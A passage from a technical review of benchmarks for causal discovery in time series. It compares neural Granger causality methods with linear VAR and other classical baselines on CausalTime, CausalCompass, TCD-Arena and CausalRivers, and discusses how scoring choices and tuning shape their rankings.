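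People usually trust missing edges too much. Noise, slow sampling and synchronised series can all hide a real influence, so a researcher with good reason to suspect a link should test it even if it is missing from the graph.

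## Tests against known causal graphs

Researchers know the causal graphs of few real systems. Stein and colleagues list almost 30 data sets used to test causal discovery. Apart from their own, only four combine real recordings over time with a real graph. One covers 14 aerosol variables, one covers an industrial system with 233 variables, and the other two are small parts of larger collections, with 5 and 11 variables. Most tests therefore use generated data, and the way the data are generated strongly affects which method performs best.

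### CausalTime and its graphs

The air quality, traffic and medical series in Liu and colleagues' tests come from CausalTime, which trains a neural network to forecast real recordings. It then chooses the graph's links, either from prior knowledge or by measuring which inputs matter most to the network. Finally, it splits the fitted model into a part that runs through the chosen links, a residual part and noise, and generates new series from it. The graph is correct for the new series because it is used to generate them.

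The graph that is correct for the generated data may be wrong for the real atmosphere or roads. Suppose one wind system carries pollution to two stations and reaches the first an hour before the second. A network will use the first station to forecast the second. If the importance analysis keeps that link, it becomes a true edge in the generated data, and a method that finds it is scored as correct, even though it has made the hidden-driver error described in the previous section. The benchmark also contains mainly the dependencies that a neural forecaster learned, which may favour methods that work in a similar way.

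Even with this possible advantage, the cMLP and GVAR both had AUROCs below 0.7 on all three sets in Liu and colleagues' runs.

### CausalCompass: one broken assumption at a time

In CausalCompass, Yi and colleagues start from clean data and spoil them in one way at a time. The clean data come from a linear VAR or from Lorenz-96, with 10 or 15 series and 500 or 1,000 observations. The eight changes are:

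- sensor noise
- hidden drivers
- noise whose size drifts over time
- missing values
- a mixture of continuous and yes/no variables
- trends with seasonal cycles
- rescaling each series to mean 0 and variance 1
- rescaling each series to the range from 0 to 1

The benchmark covers 11 methods and more than 110,000 runs in total. Four of the methods are neural, namely the cMLP, the cLSTM, CUTS+ and its predecessor CUTS, which alternates between filling in missing values and learning the graph. The benchmark includes no self-explaining, additive or derivative-based networks, so it cannot be used to rank GVAR, NAVAR or JRNGC.

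The next table shows averages over the clean data and all eight changes, for 10 series and 1,000 observations. PCMCI builds a graph from tests of whether two values are still related once others are known, and DYNOTEARS fits a linear model with delayed and same-step effects. The last two rows are altered versions of the cMLP. Each cell gives AUROC, then AUPRC. Chance AUPRC is 0.11 for the linear system and 0.33 for Lorenz-96.

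| | Linear system | Lorenz-96 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear VAR | 0.852 / 0.614 | 0.741 / 0.550 |
| Lasso VAR | 0.868 / 0.683 | 0.768 / 0.594 |
| PCMCI | 0.884 / 0.567 | 0.746 / 0.545 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.892 / 0.726 | 0.725 / 0.568 |
| cMLP | 0.895 / 0.792 | 0.718 / 0.621 |
| cLSTM | 0.956 / 0.899 | 0.808 / 0.739 |
| CUTS | 0.778 / 0.563 | 0.756 / 0.675 |
| CUTS+ | 0.908 / 0.778 | 0.861 / 0.816 |
| cMLP with linear units | 0.911 / 0.815 | 0.583 / 0.445 |
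| cMLP without the penalty | 0.768 / 0.521 | 0.671 / 0.567 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that a neural method is best in most scenarios, but this refers to the best of four networks, which differs between scenarios. On Lorenz-96, the cMLP has a lower AUROC than both VARs but a higher AUPRC.

### How the scoring handicaps the classical methods

VARLiNGAM, the linear method that came close to UnCLe earlier, did worse than guessing in CausalCompass on clean data from a linear VAR, with an AUROC of 0.482. VARLiNGAM is designed for non-Gaussian noise and these data have Gaussian noise, but it scored the same 0.482 when the noise was exponential. In an appendix, Yi and colleagues searched for the best cutoff for every method, and VARLiNGAM then recovered the linear graph with no errors.

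The main results of Yi and colleagues almost certainly compare finished graphs from most of the classical methods with graded rankings from the neural methods. A method that returns only a yes or a no for each edge has one point on its ROC curve, so its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. Lorenz-96 with 10 series has 30 true edges and 60 non-edges, so balanced accuracy averaged over five data sets must be a multiple of 1/600. In a test of different sampling steps, every AUROC they report for the two VARs, PCMCI, VARLiNGAM, DYNOTEARS and NTS-NOTEARS (which uses convolutional networks but which they class as score-based) is such a multiple, while none of the scores for the four neural methods is.

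A ranking has an advantage here, because the same weights can rank the edges almost perfectly and still give a poor graph, as the cMLP's did on Lorenz-96 at F = 40. At F = 10 with the usual sampling step of 0.05, the linear VAR reached an AUROC of 0.940 in Marcinkevičs and Vogt's experiments but only 0.623 in CausalCompass.

The appendix offers a fairer comparison because it treats all the methods alike. It counts the missing and false edges in each graph, divides by the number of true edges, and uses the cutoff that gives the lowest result. A perfect graph scores 0 and an empty one scores 1. The cutoff still depends on the true graph, which flatters every method, but no longer only some of them. These are the scores on Lorenz-96 at F = 10:

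| Errors per true edge | Clean | Hidden drivers | Sensor noise | Missing values | Trend and season | Rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear VAR | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| cMLP, small training steps | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| cMLP, large training steps | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| cLSTM, small training steps | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
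| cLSTM, large training steps | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| CUTS+ | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

The networks kept their advantage on Lorenz-96. With large training steps, a neural method was the sole winner in six of the nine Lorenz-96 scenarios, tied for first in two, and lost only on trends. On the linear system, it was the sole winner in three scenarios, tied in four and lost in two. A neural network therefore justifies its extra computing time mainly when the system is non-linear. On one data set with 10 series, a VAR took about one second, a cMLP 208 seconds and a cLSTM 265 seconds.

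Most of the gains on difficult data come from CUTS+. The cMLP with large steps beat the plain VAR in five of the nine Lorenz-96 scenarios and lost in the other four (hidden drivers, sensor noise, drifting noise and trends).

### What hidden drivers did in this test

On the linear system, the cMLP found 98% of the edges and reported no false ones. CUTS+ found 89% of the Lorenz-96 edges despite hidden drivers, and only 9% of the edges it reported were false. The CUTS+ result seems to contradict the previous section, where a hidden driver produced a strong false edge that no network could avoid.

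The two results are compatible because a cutoff can remove a false edge that is weaker than the true ones, and the two-series example had no true edge for comparison. The drivers in CausalCompass apparently produce weaker links than the real couplings do. On Lorenz-96, they also act on both series within the same step, so neither series responds first, whereas X responded before Y in the example. The driver's own persistence can still create a delayed link, but probably a weaker one.

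Accuracy falls as hidden influence increases. When Yi and colleagues raised the probability that a pair of series shares a hidden driver from 0.5 to 0.9, the AUROC on Lorenz-96 fell from 0.967 to 0.916 for CUTS+, from 0.917 to 0.854 for the cLSTM, and from 0.665 to 0.593 for the cMLP. A good score in this test means that a method tolerates a particular level of hidden influence, but an analyst with real data does not know what that level is.

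### Training steps, scales and trends

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected the results more than most of the broken assumptions did. On the clean linear system, the cMLP found 98% of the true edges and no false ones with rates of 0.01 or 0.1. With rates of 0.0005 or 0.001, no cutoff gave a better graph than an empty one. The cLSTM also failed completely at the lower rates, but recovered the graph without error once each series was rescaled to variance 1.

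Yi and colleagues followed Khanna and Tan in using high rates for linear data and low rates for Lorenz-96. With these rates, a neural method was best or tied for best in 13 of 18 scenarios. The count was 15 when they used high rates for all the data and 9 when they used low rates for all of it. An analyst who picks the wrong range could conclude that neural methods are no better than the classical ones.

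The learning rate also explains one of the benchmark's main results. In the main experiments, all four neural methods did much worse on Lorenz-96 when each series was rescaled to between 0 and 1. On the rescaled data, the cLSTM made 0.96 errors per true edge with the low learning rates and none with the high ones. Smaller inputs need larger weights, and with small training steps the weights may not grow large enough before training ends.

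Trends are a harder problem. The mildest version in CausalCompass adds 0.005·t·i to series i at time t, plus a small seasonal wave. After 1,000 steps, the first series has risen by 5 and the tenth by 50, while Lorenz-96 itself fluctuates by only a few units. The trend is therefore larger than the signal in most of the series, although Yi and colleagues call this the weak setting. Adding it lowered the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.512 for the cMLP and from 0.999 to 0.492 for CUTS+, but only from 0.833 to 0.825 for the linear VAR.

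Yi and colleagues do not give a reason. A likely reason is that a linear model with two or more lags can easily fit a straight line, because each value is twice the previous value minus the one before that, while a network with ReLU units has to learn this relation over a growing range of values. Higher learning rates did not help much, so anyone using these networks should remove trends before training.

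The seasonal part matters too. With a stronger trend and a wave 24 times as large, the VAR also dropped, to 0.695.

### What the ablations show

The altered cMLPs in the first table were meant to explain why neural methods do well. Without the penalty, AUPRC on the linear system fell from 0.792 to 0.521, which supports the case for sparse inputs. On Lorenz-96 it fell less, from 0.621 to 0.567.

The other ablation replaces the ReLU units with linear ones, making the whole network linear. Its AUROC on Lorenz-96 fell from 0.718 to 0.583, and Yi and colleagues conclude that the ability to represent non-linear effects is essential there. But the plain VAR, which is also linear, scored 0.741 on the same data, even with the handicap of yes-or-no scoring. So part of the drop in AUROC must come from how the altered network was trained or penalised. On the linear system, the altered network did slightly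 better than the original cMLP, as expected.

The sampling step also affects the scores. The main experiments sample Lorenz-96 every 0.1 time units, twice the usual step. With a finer step, the dependencies in the sampled series match the published graph more closely, but each direct effect is smaller. With steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, the AUROC of the cMLP was 0.999, 0.999 and 0.821, and that of CUTS+ was 0.999, 0.915 and 0.630.

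### TCD-Arena: many violations of a mostly linear system

Some benchmarks leave out neural Granger causality networks. TimeGraph, a 2025 benchmark with trends, missing data and similar complications, relies on a few hand-written systems. Yi and colleagues note that it evaluates only methods based on independence tests.

In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test that breaks assumptions in 33 ways, each at five levels of severity, in systems of 5 or 7 series. They ran ten methods, with 143 combinations of settings in total, on 252,000 generated data sets, which made about 36 million runs.

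TCD-Arena covers few neural methods. It includes NTS-NOTEARS and CausalPretraining, a network trained beforehand on simulated systems that outputs a graph for new data without further training. It leaves out the cMLP, cLSTM, CUTS+ and the self-explaining GVAR. Readers could easily miss the last omission, because TCD-Arena uses the label "GVAR" for an ordinary linear VAR.

The score is again the number of errors per true edge at the best cutoff, averaged over all violations and severities. Each method uses the configuration with its best average throughout.

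| Errors per true edge | Lag-resolved graph | Summary graph |
|---|---|---|
| VARLiNGAM | 0.408 | 0.334 |
| Linear VAR | 0.424 | 0.330 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.445 | 0.365 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.445 | 0.358 |
| CausalPretraining | 0.530 | 0.440 |
| Plain cross-correlation | 0.582 | 0.453 |
| PCMCI | 0.601 | 0.447 |
| Weighted combination of all methods | 0.362 | 0.281 |

The linear VAR is best among the single methods for summary graphs, by 0.004, and VARLiNGAM is best for lag-resolved ones. Linear methods had an advantage because 29 of the 33 violations leave every causal effect linear. The other four replace some or all effects with non-linear functions of a single source, but the effects of different sources still add up, so no system contains a product of two series.

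The weighted combination in the last row made about 11% fewer errors than the best single method on lag-resolved graphs. Stein and colleagues learned its weights from extra simulated data with the same 33 violations, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of data.

In TCD-Arena, setting the maximum lag two steps too short raised the VAR's errors on the lag-resolved graph from 0.424 to 0.782 per true edge, while setting it two steps too long raised them only to 0.467. Every method that needs a maximum lag showed the same pattern, so it is safer to allow too many lags than too few when fitting a Granger model.

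Results also depended on tuning. Averaged over all its settings, NTS-NOTEARS made 0.634 errors per true edge, more than plain cross-correlation. The VAR's only setting was whether to rank edges by p-value or by coefficient size. It averaged 0.515 errors per true edge across the two options and 0.424 with the better one, so the worse one must have made about 0.606, also more than cross-correlation.

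### Real recordings

Yi and colleagues also report results on eight data sets that they call real, and write that neural methods did better overall. Five of the eight are the DREAM3 gene networks, which are simulated. Another run of the cMLP on these networks gave AUROCs between 0.530 and 0.589. The fMRI set comes from the same family of simulations as NetSim, and Stein and colleagues classify it as not real. The finance set, with 25 series of 4,000 steps, is probably also simulated.

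The last dataset, on Arctic sea ice, has 12 ice and atmosphere variables and 468 time points. The 11 methods had AUROCs between 0.492 (CUTS+) and 0.569 (lasso VAR), with the cLSTM at 0.566 and the cMLP at 0.549. All of them were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though Yi and colleagues had used the reference graph to help choose the settings.

These low scores do not necessarily mean that the methods failed. The reference graph represents what experts believe about the Arctic, and it may be incomplete. The number of observations, 468, also suggests monthly data over 39 years. If so, many of the effects would fall inside a single time step, where Granger methods cannot detect them, because the atmosphere can act on sea ice within days.

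### CausalRivers

Rivers give a more trustworthy graph, because water flows downhill and maps show its course. CausalRivers by Stein and colleagues contains discharge in cubic metres per second at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. The data cover 2019 to 2023 at 15-minute intervals, or about 175,000 time points per station. Stein and colleagues built the graph from information from state agencies, remote sensing and Wikipedia, and checked every edge by hand. It has 651 edges in eastern Germany and 490 in Bavaria. A separate set covers 42 stations on and around the Elbe during a flood in autumn 2024.

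The full graph is too large for most methods, so researchers sample small connected groups of stations from it. Simulations often omit the features that make these groups difficult. Rain acts as a hidden driver, seasons and floods change the behaviour of the series, and delays vary with distance. Water moving at one metre per second takes 10 hours, or 40 time steps, to travel 36 kilometres, but a cMLP with five lags uses only the last 75 minutes of data.

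Stein and colleagues include some deliberately naive rules for comparison. One ignores time and draws an arrow from station 1 to station 2 if station 2 has the higher average flow, since a large river rarely runs into a smaller one.

This rule is a strong baseline. If we leave out rivers that split, a connected group of three stations is either a chain along one river or two tributaries that meet. Both have two true edges and four non-edges. If the average flow always grows downstream, the rule finds both true edges and one false edge, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875.

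A variant allows each station only one arrow, to the station with the next larger flow. This gives a perfect graph for the chain. For the tributaries, it draws an arrow from the smaller one to the larger one instead of to the river below them, and the AUROC drops to 0.625. Choosing the station with the largest flow instead gives a perfect graph for the tributaries and an AUROC of 0.625 for the chain. A third variant chooses the station with the highest cross-correlation, so it uses the time series again.

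Stein and colleagues found that simple strategies performed well on the river data, while many causal discovery methods performed poorly. In the later TCD-Arena study, the linear VAR was the most robust method for summary graphs. The comparison included a few recent deep learning methods but not the cMLP, the cLSTM or the self-explaining GVAR. It therefore shows that a linear model is a strong baseline on river data, but not that the standard neural Granger methods would perform worse.

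### Why the benchmarks disagree

Neural methods perform better in CausalCompass, while a linear VAR performs better in CausalRivers and, for summary graphs, in TCD-Arena. The type of dynamics probably explains most of this difference. In Lorenz-96, each series responds to a product of its neighbours. In CausalRivers, the flow below a confluence is close to the sum of the delayed flows above it, plus rain and local inflow. A linear model can represent such a sum almost exactly, so a neural network can improve on it only slightly and has more ways to overfit. The CausalCompass results support this explanation, because the neural methods' lead is clear on Lorenz-96 and small on the linear system once all the methods have a searched cutoff.

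The choice of severity levels also worked against the VAR in CausalCompass. For each broken assumption, Yi and colleagues set the mildest level at the point where the VAR's performance began to drop and the harshest where it was close to guessing. Any method whose weaknesses differ from the VAR's will look robust on that scale. TCD-Arena calibrated its levels in the same way using plain cross-correlation, which finished near the bottom.

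The number of series explains little of the difference, since all three benchmarks use small graphs. Tuning probably explains some of it, because CausalCompass and CausalRivers both report each method's results at its best settings, which can help a network more than a VAR. But Yi and colleagues reached nearly the same ranking with one fixed configuration per method, so tuning cannot be the main cause.

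The benchmarks also overlap too little to settle the question. TCD-Arena did not include CUTS+ or the cLSTM, the best-performing methods in CausalCompass. NTS-NOTEARS, the only network in both benchmarks, was mediocre in each. Running CUTS+ and the cLSTM on the river data, with the same cutoff rules as for the VAR, would show whether the neural advantage depends on Lorenz-96.

### Grading against interventions

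An experiment that disturbs one series and records the others would provide a better reference than an expert's graph. Stein and colleagues list a real dataset with 622 variables, recorded from single cells whose genes researchers had perturbed. It has no time dimension, so Granger methods cannot be tested on it. The DREAM3 contest supplied both time courses and the results of disabling each gene, but the data were simulated.

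Grading a Granger graph with such data needs care because disabling a gene also affects genes it drives only indirectly. If gene 1 drives gene 2 and gene 2 drives gene 3, disabling gene 1 changes both of the others, but a correct Granger graph has only the edges 1 → 2 and 2 → 3. If every response counts as an edge, the correct graph gets a lower score than one that wrongly adds 1 → 3. A fairer test compares the genes that responded with all the genes that can be reached from gene 1 by following arrows in the learned graph. However, this test gives both graphs the same score. Telling them apart would require disabling gene 1 while holding gene 2 constant.

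Of the benchmarks with real recordings, CausalRivers comes closest to experimental evidence, although nobody ran an experiment. Releasing water at a station would raise the flow below it but not above it, so the direction of every edge has a clear physical meaning.
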